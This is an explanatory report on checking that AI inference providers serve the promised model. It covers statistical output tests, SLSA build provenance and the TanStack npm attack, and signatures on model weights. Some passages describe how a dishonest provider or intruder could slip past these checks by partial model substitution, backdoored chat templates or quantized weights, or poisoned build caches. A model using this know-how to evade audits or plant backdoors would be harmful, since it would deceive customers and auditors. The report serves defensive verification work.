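A stronger attack has since weakened that advice. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four types of card with error correction off, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the 2025 work. With error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error per hour on an A6000, and each error made the GPU unusable until a reset. The researchers also showed that an ordinary user could gain administrative control of the machine, which would let the attacker tamper with the kernel. All these results come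 from cards with GDDR6 memory. Data-centre cards such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100 use a different type, so the results don't establish that the attacks work on them.

### Comparing outputs with reference weights

Since file checks miss all of these faults, an auditor may want to test the answers as well. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a statistical question: could the service's replies have come from the same distribution as replies from the published weights? They put the same prompts to both and measured how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. The test statistic, called the Maximum Mean Discrepancy, is then

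```
  average similarity between two reference replies
+ average similarity between two service replies
- 2 × average similarity between a reference reply and a service reply
```

If all three averages are 0.30, the result is 0. If replies from different sources are less alike, with an average of 0.25, the result rises to 0.10. To find out how large a result chance alone could produce, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recompute the result each time.

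In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one model, covering nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit weights as genuine, lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%, and failed an endpoint if at least five of ten repeated tests rejected it. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was. These results are two years old and shouldn't be taken as evidence about the companies' current services.

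The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the model, which can be expensive to run. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2, an open-weight model whose official guide specifies at least 16 GPUs to run its 8-bit weights with long inputs.

### When honest providers fail the test

A statistical test may correctly find that two sets of replies differ and still mislead the auditor about the weights. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran genuine models with a system prompt of the sort a provider might add. Gao and colleagues' test rejected these models 67% of the time, and the rank-based test from 2025 rejected them 53% of the time.

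Wang and colleagues therefore looked at actions instead of text. They offered a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and recorded which one it chose. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and adding a system prompt changes these preferences less than it changes wording. With 20 scenarios and 50 samples of each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models and never mistook a model for a different one when comparing it with itself. With added system prompts, the false-alarm rate was 7%.

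*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with honest variation in another way, and is aimed at a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. The auditor runs the claimed model on each reply and calculates how surprising the reply is:

```
z = (total surprise - expected surprise) / standard deviation
```

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The provider's temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, tends to shift the scores of all replies together. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the scores center around zero and counts the replies that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal curve, an honest batch of 200 replies would contain fewer than one such reply on average. In practice, the auditor sets the threshold by simulating honest deployments with various settings.

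On 26 endpoints that appeared honest from their documentation and a short probe, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When the researchers set the two older tests to tolerate the same range of honest deployments, neither test ever detected a 10% substitution in the settings compared. But even with 400 requests, *API-TAIL* failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

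An auditor who allows for legitimate differences between deployments has to decide in advance which differences are legitimate. *API-TAIL* counts 8-bit weights as legitimate, so it would be a poor way to check the provider's promise of 16-bit weights, because a provider that broke the promise would look like one of the legitimate deployments.

### Which model is it?

A less demanding test identifies only which known model the replies most resemble. Parikh had 94 models answer questions such as "Name a smell" in one word, and counted how often each model gave each answer. One model may tend to answer "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) where most say "lavender". To identify an unknown endpoint, Parikh calculated how probable its answers would be for each of the 94 models and picked the model with the highest total. With forty answers, this method identified the right model 92.5%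 of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

In October 2026, Parikh tested 96 endpoints for 13 open models on OpenRouter. Ninety-two matched the advertised model. One of the other four, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, was Gemma 4, Google's open model. Its responses gave its name as Gemma 4, and the billed token counts matched Gemma 4's. Another matched the advertised model with its reasoning mode turned off. Parikh could not explain the remaining two, which appeared to be different models from one run to the next.

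Parikh's 4 mismatches in 96 and Gao and colleagues' 11 failures in 31 are not directly comparable, because the two audits tested different things. A quantized Llama model is still closer to Llama than to any other model, so it could fail Gao and colleagues' test and pass Parikh's. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model, and 22 of the 96 differed from their peers, including 18 that matched the model they claimed.

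Substitution seems to be more common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 such resellers, used in 187 academic papers, and examined three in detail. Wang and colleagues report that 11 of the 24 endpoints tested failed an identity check. One reseller's supposed GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

### A difference without a cause

Output tests measure the combined effect of everything in the configuration. The same shift in wording could come from quantization, an adapter, a different temperature, an added prompt or a bug like Anthropic's. Parikh found that of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before nearly every answer, three never did, and one did so 38% of the time. That could make an endpoint's outputs differ from the others' even if all 15 used identical weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports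 a test that could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model. The test is impressively sensitive, but if nearly every pair of providers differs, finding a difference is weak evidence of cheating.

Additional evidence sometimes narrows down the cause. Parikh found that one endpoint for Kimi K2.5 billed 19 more input tokens than the others, and that the difference fell to one token when the caller supplied a system prompt. This suggests that the provider added a default system prompt when the caller didn't supply one.

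Comparing a service with its own past requires no trusted copy. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a monitor that uses prompts for which two or more next tokens are almost equally likely, because even a slight change to the model can change which one it outputs. The monitor found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days, and hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) includes a case in which the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. The likely cause was a superficial change to the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, rather than to the weights. This kind of monitoring can't detect a provider that used the wrong model from the first day.

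### Why identical models give different answers

A simple test is to set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, and check whether the service and the trusted copy return identical text. When Cai and colleagues tried this with two small models and 100 prompts, the outputs from commercial services never exactly matched those from the local copies.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In one common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 twice to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling at once. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then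 differ too. Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B, a large open-weight model, gave 80 different answers to 1,000 requests at temperature zero.

An auditor therefore has to allow for some difference between honest copies, and a small enough substitution can fall within that allowance. Cai and colleagues mixed genuine replies with substitutes from an 8-bit model. Once the 8-bit model's share fell to 20%, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the mixture about as often as it flagged an honest service.

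### Recomputation and cryptographic proofs

Stronger checks are possible if the provider cooperates. In a recomputation check, the auditor runs the promised weights on the same prompt and compares the result with the provider's answer. In *DiFR* (2025), the two sides share the random seed used to pick tokens, which removes deliberate randomness but leaves small numerical differences. Running a model over finished answers takes fairly little computation. *API-TAIL* needed two to eight minutes on one GPU for 200 answers from models of about 30 billion parameters. A cryptographic proof of inference would let a customer verify, without rerunning the model or seeing the weights, that particular weights produced an answer, but the proof takes a lot of computation to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. That figure is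 too old to indicate how long a proof would now take for a 70-billion-parameter language model, although Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial in 2025.

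## What does signed build provenance prove about a package?

An auditor who finds that the inference server's files match a freshly downloaded wheel still has to trust the wheel. The project's build system compiled and packed it, and an intruder on that system could have added code that appears nowhere in the public source. *Attestable builds* (Hugenroth, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In 2020 attackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and inserted malicious code into its updates without changing the source repository. In 2024 an attacker hid a malicious file in the release archive of the XZ Utils package, and the file was not in the project's repository.

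A provenance statement lets the auditor trace one step further back, from the wheel to the commit the project built it from. How reliable that link is depends on who signed the statement and what else was running on the build machine at the time.

### From a commit to a signature

Suppose the inference-server project keeps its source code on GitHub and builds its releases with GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. A file in the repository, `release.yml`, defines the job, which GitHub calls a workflow. When a maintainer marks a commit as release 2.4.0, the following happens:

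1. GitHub starts a new virtual machine, and the workflow builds the wheel on it.
2. The workflow requests an identity token from GitHub. This is a short-lived signed message that identifies the repository, the workflow file, the commit, and the branch or tag.
3. A signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, a certification authority. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature on the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the workflow. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
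4. The signing program writes a provenance statement that contains the wheel's hash, signs it with the private key, and discards that key.
5. The program enters the signature in Rekor, a transparency log. A timestamp shows that the signature dates from the ten minutes in which the certificate was valid.

Fulcio and Rekor belong to Sigstore, an open-source project that runs free signing services. With Sigstore, the inference-server project never has to store a signing key that somebody could steal. The maintainers can also search the log for unexpected signatures in their workflow's name. But anyone who gains control of the workflow, even for a few minutes, can sign as the project.

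PyPI and npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, also accept identity tokens as permission to upload a release, which is known as trusted publishing. It replaces long-lived upload passwords, which attackers often steal. But it also lets someone who hijacks the workflow publish releases as well as sign them.

### The statement, field by field

The statement uses a format from in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of software production. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies one or more files by hash, and a predicate, which contains the claims about them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") defines a predicate for builds. Here is a shortened statement for an imaginary package, with plain descriptions in place of some long identifiers:

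```
subject
    name:      example_server-2.4.0-py3-none-any.whl
    sha256:    7c1e...
predicateType: SLSA provenance, version 1
predicate
    buildDefinition
        buildType:         GitHub Actions workflow
        externalParameters
            repository:    example-org/example-server
            workflow:      release.yml
            ref:           refs/tags/v2.4.0
        resolvedDependencies
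            example-org/example-server at commit a91f...
    runDetails
        builder.id:        GitHub-hosted runner
```

The `subject` ties the statement to one specific file, so the statement no longer applies if anyone changes the wheel. The `predicateType` identifies the kind of claim, since an in-toto statement could instead contain vulnerability scan results. The `buildType` defines how a verifier should interpret the parameters that follow.

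The `externalParameters` are the inputs that someone outside the build platform can choose, here the repository, the workflow file and the tag. The `builder.id` identifies the platform that ran the build, here one of GitHub's own virtual machines.

The `resolvedDependencies` field lists what the build fetched, including the exact commit. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification requires only a best effort to make this list complete, even at the highest level, so the build may have used a library that isn't listed.

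The specification also lets the build's own steps report the hash of the output file. A workflow could therefore report the hash of a file compiled elsewhere, and the provenance would list that file as the workflow's output. This adds little risk, because a workflow could just as easily download the file and output it. In both cases, the provenance shows which workflow output the file, and an auditor has to read the workflow to learn how it produced the file.

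PyPI accepts SLSA provenance, but its usual publishing tool creates a statement with an empty predicate. The statement contains the file's hash, and the certificate identifies the workflow that uploaded the file. Together they are evidence of who published the file, but they give no detail about how the publisher built it.

Many packages on both registries have no provenance statement. A user who knows that a project always publishes provenance can refuse a release that lacks it, which helps against an attacker who has stolen only a maintainer's password. For other projects, a user can't infer anything from a missing statement.

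### Checking a statement against an expectation

As the specification puts it, "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". A verifier first decides which build platforms to trust, and how far. For each package, it then takes these steps:

1. Verify the signature on the statement.
2. Hash the package and compare the result with the subject.
3. Confirm that the predicate is SLSA build provenance.
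4. Look up the signing identity and the `builder.id` in the list of trusted builders.
5. Compare the build type and external parameters with the expected values, and reject the package if there is a parameter the verifier doesn't recognise.
6. If desired, repeat the process for the package's dependencies.

The first three steps establish only that a valid statement exists, and anyone can obtain one. Suppose an attacker copies the inference server's repository to their own GitHub account, adds code that steals customers' prompts, and runs the same workflow there. GitHub issues a genuine token for the attacker's repository and Fulcio issues a genuine certificate. Apart from the hashes, the resulting statement differs from the official one only in the repository that it names:

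```
                 expected                       received
repository       example-org/example-server     helpful-dev/example-server
workflow         release.yml                    release.yml
ref              refs/tags/v2.4.0               refs/tags/v2.4.0
builder.id       GitHub-hosted runner           GitHub-hosted runner
```

A verifier that trusts all GitHub-hosted machines would accept this package at step 4. Only step 5 detects the problem, and only if the verifier already has the correct repository's name to check against. A tool that shows a green tick for "has provenance" may have checked only as far as step 3.

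A project may publish the expected values, or the verifier may record the values from the first release it sees and expect the same ones afterwards. The second method fails if the first release was malicious. Some values are hard to predict. SLSA's *Build* guidance for verifiers gives the example of a parameter listing every build command, which would change too often for anyone to check. It recommends keeping the commands in a file in the repository and recording only the repository as a parameter.

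A verifier prevents some common attacks when it compares the repository named in a package's provenance with the one it expects. For example, an attacker may upload a package under a name that a company's build system will fetch by mistake. The attacker can sign that package, but can't produce a provenance statement that names the genuine project's repository without first getting into that project's build process.

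### Whom each level asks the user to trust

SLSA sorts builds into levels. Level 1 provenance need not be signed, and SLSA's overview describes it as trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance, which protects the package from tampering after the build. Level 3 adds protection from tampering during the build.

At Level 2, the user has to trust every developer who can influence the project's build. The platform must have some control that stops the build's own steps from falsifying provenance, but the specification sets no minimum strength for it. The stated purpose is to deter people who have something to lose, such as an employee who could be fired.

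At Level 3, the user trusts the build platform instead. The platform must keep its signing key out of reach of the build steps. It must also prevent a build from altering another running at the same time, leaving anything behind that affects a later build, or putting false entries into a cache that another build uses. A cache stores downloaded or partly built files to save time on the next run.

GitHub's route to Level 3 requires a project to build with a shared workflow instead of writing its own. The user then has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

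Neither level protects against a dishonest platform operator. If the provider in the running example modifies the inference server and builds it on its own machines, it controls both the builder and the signing key. It could then sign a well-formed statement about a build that never happened, so the customer would still be relying on the provider's word.

### The TanStack attack of 11 May 2026

TanStack develops open-source libraries for building websites. Between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, two per package. Installing any of these versions ran a program that stole passwords and access keys, then published infected versions of other packages the victim maintained. The vulnerability database OSV carries the official advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026).

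A day earlier, the attacker had proposed a change to one of TanStack's repositories, as anyone on GitHub can. One of TanStack's workflows automatically ran the proposed code before maintainers had reviewed it, and the code put altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used. When maintainers later merged unrelated work, the genuine release workflow loaded those files and ran the attacker's code. That code took the identity token and used it to publish packages directly to npm, without a stolen npm password or upload token.

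All 84 versions had valid provenance. According to the SLSA project's analysis of the attack, the provenance statements listed the correct repository, workflow, branch and builder, and looked just like those on legitimate releases. Nobody had forged them; the release workflow had run from the official source code, with malicious code from the cache running alongside it.

The attack reached 42 packages at once because the workflow's identity could publish every package tied to that repository. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports that other TanStack libraries, including Query, Table and Form, were not affected, presumably because the project publishes them from different repositories.

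Outside researchers spotted the malicious versions after about 20 minutes. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* says the quick discovery was partly luck, because the malware had accidentally broken the release workflow's tests. TanStack acknowledged that the attack might otherwise have stayed hidden for much longer.

Twenty minutes was still long enough for the malware to spread. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages by the end of the day, as well as some on PyPI. The affected packages included the official JavaScript client of the language model developer Mistral AI. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was also a victim. According to its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, an intruder began copying its code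 repositories on 14 May and demanded money on 15 May, a day before the company confirmed the break-in.

### Level 2 or Level 3?

The SLSA project says that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build Level 2, and that a platform meeting Level 3 would have blocked the route this attack used. It was replying to many reports that implied SLSA's strongest protection had failed. Unit 42, for instance, called the attack the first documented case of a worm publishing malicious npm packages with valid Build Level 3 provenance.

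A build platform that allows the TanStack attack doesn't meet SLSA Level 3. SLSA has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its specification supports it. Level 3 requires that no build be able to plant false entries in another build's cache, and that build steps have no access to the secrets used for signing. In the TanStack attack, code from one build planted files in a cache that another build used, then took the signing identity from inside the second build.

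A verifier assigns the level at step 4, by looking up the builder in its own list, but people talk about levels as if they were part of the statement, which makes the mistake easier to make. The specification's sample list includes a builder with a claimed level of 3 that the verifier trusts only to Level 2. "Valid Level 3 provenance" therefore means that the signature is valid and that somebody has judged the platform to meet Level 3, and the signature is no evidence for that judgement.

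If people assign SLSA levels after the fact, Level 3's guarantee may be impossible to refute, because they can always conclude that a breached platform never met it. A user who wants to rely on Level 3 should therefore find out beforehand who assessed the platform and whether they tested the isolation between builds.

SLSA acknowledges that checking for the expected builder would not have stopped the attack, because the builder, repository and workflow were all the expected ones. Unit 42 blames npm settings that allowed publishing from anywhere in the repository instead of only from one workflow on a protected branch. The narrower setting would presumably have accepted the token too, since Unit 42 reports that it came from `release.yml` on the main branch.

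Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure", which is unusual for a run that has just released software. Standard provenance checkers ignore a run's status. SLSA suggests an alert whenever a failed run publishes something, but an attacker who avoided breaking the tests would not trigger it.

### Isolated builds and reviewed source

The most direct remedy is to isolate builds from each other. GitHub's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (2026) reports that workflows that outsiders can trigger have had read-only access to the shared cache since June, so a proposed change can no longer reach the release workflow through the cache. That alone doesn't meet Level 3, which also requires keeping the signing credentials away from the build steps. Heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack turned off its caches and removed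 the trigger that had run outsiders' code.

Some of GitHub's other changes limit the damage when a build goes wrong. In May 2026, npm introduced optional staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor. An attacker who has only the workflow's token then can't publish a release. Since July, Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to a project's dependencies, has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, unless the release fixes a security problem. A project that updated only through Dependabot under this rule would have avoided the TanStack malware, which researchers found in minutes.

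Three weeks later, on 1 June 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's hijacked GitHub account to push malicious commits to several of the company's repositories without any code review, Unit 42 reports. Red Hat's workflows then built at least 32 npm packages from those commits, with valid provenance. Even a perfectly isolated build platform would have produced the same malicious packages, because this time the malicious code was in the source.

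SLSA 1.2 has a separate set of levels, the Source Track, for this kind of problem. It covers signed evidence about how a commit entered the repository, such as which accounts were involved and whether the project's review rules were in force. A user can require this evidence in addition to build provenance. The Red Hat commits skipped review, so they should have failed such a requirement. The TanStack releases could have passed it, because their source commits were legitimate and the malicious code arrived through the cache.

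Review has its own limits. A reviewer can approve a harmful change that looks convincing, and two colluding maintainers can approve each other's.

Few organisations have time to check all this evidence for every dependency, so SLSA allows a verifier they trust to do the checks once and publish a signed summary of the result. The user then relies on the verifier's policy as well as its honesty, and has to know whether the verifier compared the source with an expected value or only found a valid signature.

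### Building the package again

Another way to test a provenance statement is to repeat the build. If an independent party builds the same commit on its own machines and gets a file with the same hash, then the original build machine didn't add anything. A clean rebuild of the TanStack packages would not have used the poisoned cache, so the result would have differed from the malicious versions on npm.

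For this to work, the build must be reproducible, which means that the same source, tools and instructions always produce the same bytes. Ordinary builds often don't. Suppose two honest machines build the inference server at 9:00 and 9:05, and the packaging tool writes the time into each wheel. The program code is identical, but the hashes are completely different, and a verifier can't tell from them whether the cause is a timestamp or a back door. Hugenroth and colleagues list other causes, including the path of the build folder and the order in which the disk returns file names. Some packages also contain digital signatures that differ with every build because the signing method uses random numbers.

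Removing these differences takes a lot of work, because one unreproducible dependency can make every package that includes it unreproducible too. The Linux distribution Debian took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. Its share of unreproducible packages fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release, and the remaining packages are probably the hardest to fix.

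Independent rebuilders can be useful even if a build is not exactly reproducible. SLSA describes organisations that build packages from source on isolated machines and publish the results in their own repositories. A user who downloads from one of these repositories avoids any compromise of the original build system, but has to trust the rebuilder's build system instead.

Rebuilding protects users only if somebody does it continuously and before users install the package. The TanStack attacker published everything in six minutes. A rebuild would not have exposed the Red Hat malware, because anyone who built the malicious commits would have reproduced it. Rebuilding can also fail to reveal a compromised compiler if all the rebuilders use it. Customers can't rebuild closed-source software.

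### Builds inside attested hardware

Hugenroth and colleagues propose a method for builds that nobody can easily repeat. They run the build inside a TEE (a hardware-isolated area), and the hardware signs a report of what happened:

1. The TEE starts a machine image whose source code is public.
2. A program in the image downloads the project's source and records its hash before running any of it.
3. The program runs the build in a sandbox, a restricted environment inside the TEE.
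4. The program hashes the finished package, and the hardware signs a report that covers the machine image and both hashes.

The TEE protects the build from the cloud company that owns the machine. A project's build scripts can contain any code, so the sandbox is meant to stop a malicious script from interfering with the program that records the hashes. The TanStack attacker succeeded because code inside the build could reach the signing identity.

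The method adds 42 seconds at the start and slows the build by about 14%, or by up to 68% with a stricter sandbox. A one-hour build would take about 69 minutes, or up to about 101 with the stricter sandbox. The researchers built the Clang compiler without changing its source code or build scripts and also tested packages that Debian had been unable to make reproducible.

A user of such a build must trust the hardware's manufacturer and have a reference value for the machine image. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first image reproducible so that others can compute the value. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a system that does this. It produces an ordinary SLSA provenance document, which existing tools can read, and puts the document's hash into the hardware's signed report.

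*Kettle* comes from Confidential.ai, the company that develops the system. According to the paper, the design doesn't protect against physical attacks on the machine. An inner sandbox is planned but not yet built, so a malicious build script has fewer barriers between it and the program that writes the provenance. Few users will compute the reference value themselves. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether people can reproduce the software that runs in TEEs, describes the task as beyond the technical ability of most end users. In practice they will get the value from somebody else, whom they must also trust.

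Attested builds can work with secret source code, which is a clear advantage over rebuilding. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the builder publishes a report that source code with a given hash, built under settings with a given hash, produced an artifact with a given measurement. The customer never sees the code. The report is useful only if somebody the customer trusts has inspected the code with that hash. Otherwise, the customer learns only that some unknown source produced the program.

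*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores cryptographic proofs that a particular compiler turned a particular source program into a particular binary. These proofs would remove the need for both the rebuild and the trusted hardware, but they are a more distant possibility.

### Safe, installed, running

None of these methods shows whether a package is safe. SLSA explicitly doesn't cover code quality or organisations that deliberately publish malware. A package's level also doesn't apply to its dependencies, so a Level 3 inference server may include a library that someone built on a laptop.

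Provenance also doesn't show that anyone has installed the package. The statement for release 2.4.0 is public, so the provider could download it, send it to the customer, and keep running last year's release. Every signature would verify, and the source and builder would match what the customer expected. An auditor with access to the server's disk could link the installed files to the statement by checking the official wheel against the statement and then comparing the wheel's files with the installed ones. But this would not establish which code is running, because a process may have started before the upgrade or loaded an edited copy from another directory, as in the earlier examples. The statement describes only the machine that built the package, which GitHub normally deletes when the job ends.

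## What does a signature on model weights add?

Nobody can review model weights by reading them. A programmer reading the inference server's source code may notice a line that sends customers' prompts to a stranger, but the model in the running example is 70 billion numbers, and numbers altered to cause harm look no different from the rest. Google called weights an "uninspectable collection" when it announced a library for signing models in 2025.

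Weights are also far larger than most software. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that Hugging Face recommends splitting them into files of about 20 gigabytes, called shards. The 140-gigabyte model would arrive as seven shards, along with its settings and tokenizer. If the publisher signed each file separately, an intruder could mix shards from two releases and every signature would still verify.

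*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a whole model. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, and engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer lead the project.

### From hashes to a signature

To sign a model with OMS, a publisher runs a program that does the following:

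1. It hashes every file in the model's folder. It can hash several files at once, which saves time with large models.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash, as an in-toto statement.
3. It signs the manifest with a Sigstore identity, a certificate or a plain key pair.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, often called `model.sig`, so the weights themselves don't change.

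After downloading the model, a user runs the same program to check the signature on the manifest, hash the files on the disk and compare those hashes with the ones in the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), requires every file to match for the model to pass.

The user also has to know whose signature to expect. With Sigstore, the user needs to know the signer's account name and the service that verifies it. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions, for example, give the email address that must appear as the signer of its Granite models. With a plain key pair, the user needs to get the public key from a trusted source.

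NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the company's certificate from its NGC Catalog, the same service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled the whole service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, although a user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

### A swapped shard and an extra file

Here is the comparison for a small imaginary model after an intruder has swapped one shard and added a file:

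```
file                               signed manifest   on disk
config.json                        3b9d...           3b9d...
tokenizer.json                     d46a...           d46a...
model-00001-of-00003.safetensors   a1f0...           a1f0...
model-00002-of-00003.safetensors   5c72...           e84d...   swapped
model-00003-of-00003.safetensors   90be...           90be...
chat_template.jinja                (not listed)      7f15...   added
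```

The swapped shard has the wrong hash, so verification fails. The added file is a chat template, which tells the inference server how to arrange a conversation before the model reads it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites attacks that put a back door in the template and leave the weights unchanged. A program that checked only the listed files would miss the added template, so the check has to cover the whole folder. IBM tells users to make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified a file before they verify. Its command skips two items that belong to the download tool. If a user also skipped the template's path, the check would miss the attack.

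Suppose the intruder now edits the manifest, replacing `5c72` with `e84d` and adding a line for the template. With an unsigned RECORD file, the same kind of edit was enough to defeat the check. Here every hash matches, but the publisher's signature no longer matches the manifest. If the intruder signs the new manifest with their own key, the signature is valid but isn't the publisher's.

A better option for the intruder is to replace the entire folder with another model that the same publisher signed, such as an older release or a much smaller model. The signature, the signer and every hash would then be correct. To detect this, the user needs to know which manifest belongs to the promised release. CoSAI suggests computing a root hash over the manifest so that other documents can refer to the model by a single value. If the provider's contract included that value, the customer could check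 the model's root hash against it.

Sigstore's public log doesn't rule out giving different models to different users, although Google claims it does. A publisher could log two signed versions and send each to different people, and the log would only make both signatures public.

### Who vouched for the weights, and who trained them

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim that a signer can make about a model:

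- Integrity: the model has this hash.
- Provenance: the model came from this process, with these inputs.
- Property: the model has some other characteristic, such as a score on a particular test.

An ordinary OMS signature supports only the integrity claim. It shows that the holder of a key vouched for certain bytes, but the key holder may not have trained the model. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* instructions use a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as their example. Meta trained the model, but NVIDIA signed this version. The signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, and a user has to trust NVIDIA about whether they are Meta's. The version's label, `bf16-tool-calling-fix`, suggests that some of the files may differ from Meta's original release.

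The timing of the signature also matters. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, and CoSAI points out that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that the training job sign the model under the job's own identity. This would close the gap, but the user would still have to trust the job. Google states that its guarantee assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. An attack like the one on TanStack's release job could also hit a training job.

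Signed provenance for training is still mostly a plan. Google (2023) acknowledged that a signature "cannot answer every question" about a model and proposed adding SLSA provenance. Two years later, Sigstore called trusted provenance for machine learning a future step, and CoSAI listed support for it among the signing project's aims.

### Why outsiders can't repeat the training

An independent rebuild can test a provenance statement for software. The equivalent for a large model would be to retrain it from the same data and compare hashes, which is rarely possible.

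Most auditors can't afford it. They would also need the training data, which few publishers name. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that 7.1% listed their training datasets.

An auditor with enough money and data to retrain the model would probably still get different weights, because the order in which numbers are added affects the rounding, as it does when a model answers prompts. A different number of GPUs or a newer version of a software library can change that order. Training adjusts the weights over many thousands of steps, each starting from the result of the one before, so a tiny early difference spreads through the model. Developers can force a fixed order, but an outsider would then need to match their hardware and software as well as their data.

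Liu and Tsai found that even a much simpler calculation was hard to repeat. Before quantizing a model, people often run it over sample text to measure which weights matter most, and save the results in a calibration file. Liu and Tsai repeated this for a small model, using the same weights and text as the publisher, and the tool release the publisher named. None of the 186 entries in their file matched the published file's bit for bit, although the typical difference was only about 0.006%. When they quantized the model with their file, 141 of its 335 tensors (arrays of weights) came out different. They didn't test training, which involves far more arithmetic of the same kind.

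If a developer signs a false statement about a training run, outsiders usually can't expose it by repeating the run. They have to rely on the developer or on evidence that someone collected during the run.

### When somebody changes the weights

A signature covers exact bytes, so it doesn't apply to modified versions of the model. Quantizing a model, fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or merging it with other models, for example by averaging their weights, produces files whose hashes don't appear in the original publisher's manifest.

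CoSAI recommends that whoever makes such a derivative sign it too. The new signature shows who made the derivative, but not which model it came from. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest quantizer can add a back door and still sign the result validly. The new signer therefore has to state which model they started from and how they changed it, and somebody has to be able to check that statement.

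Only 29.6% of models in the Hugging Face records named a base model, even in an unsigned statement, though some models have none. These declarations can also be false. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) notes that a model described as trained from scratch may be a modified copy of another. Cisco's toolkit looks for similarities in the weights, including patterns that survive fine-tuning. It can suggest that two models share an origin, but it doesn't show that one is a faithful copy of the other, which a user worried about back doors needs to know.

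### Repeating a quantization

Quantization is much easier to repeat than training, because it is a fixed calculation that an ordinary processor can do. Liu and Tsai tested whether outsiders could repeat it for the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for running quantized models on ordinary computers. Two contained no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to reproduce its file, although the original weights and any calibration file seemed to be available for 148.

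The missing item in every case was the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings used to build the quantization program, which can change the weights. Suppose a processor keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. If it rounds the product first, it gets 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1. If it does both steps in one operation and rounds only at the end, it gets 0.09. Some compilers combine the two steps by default. In quantization, such a difference can change the scale the program chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the values stored in that block.

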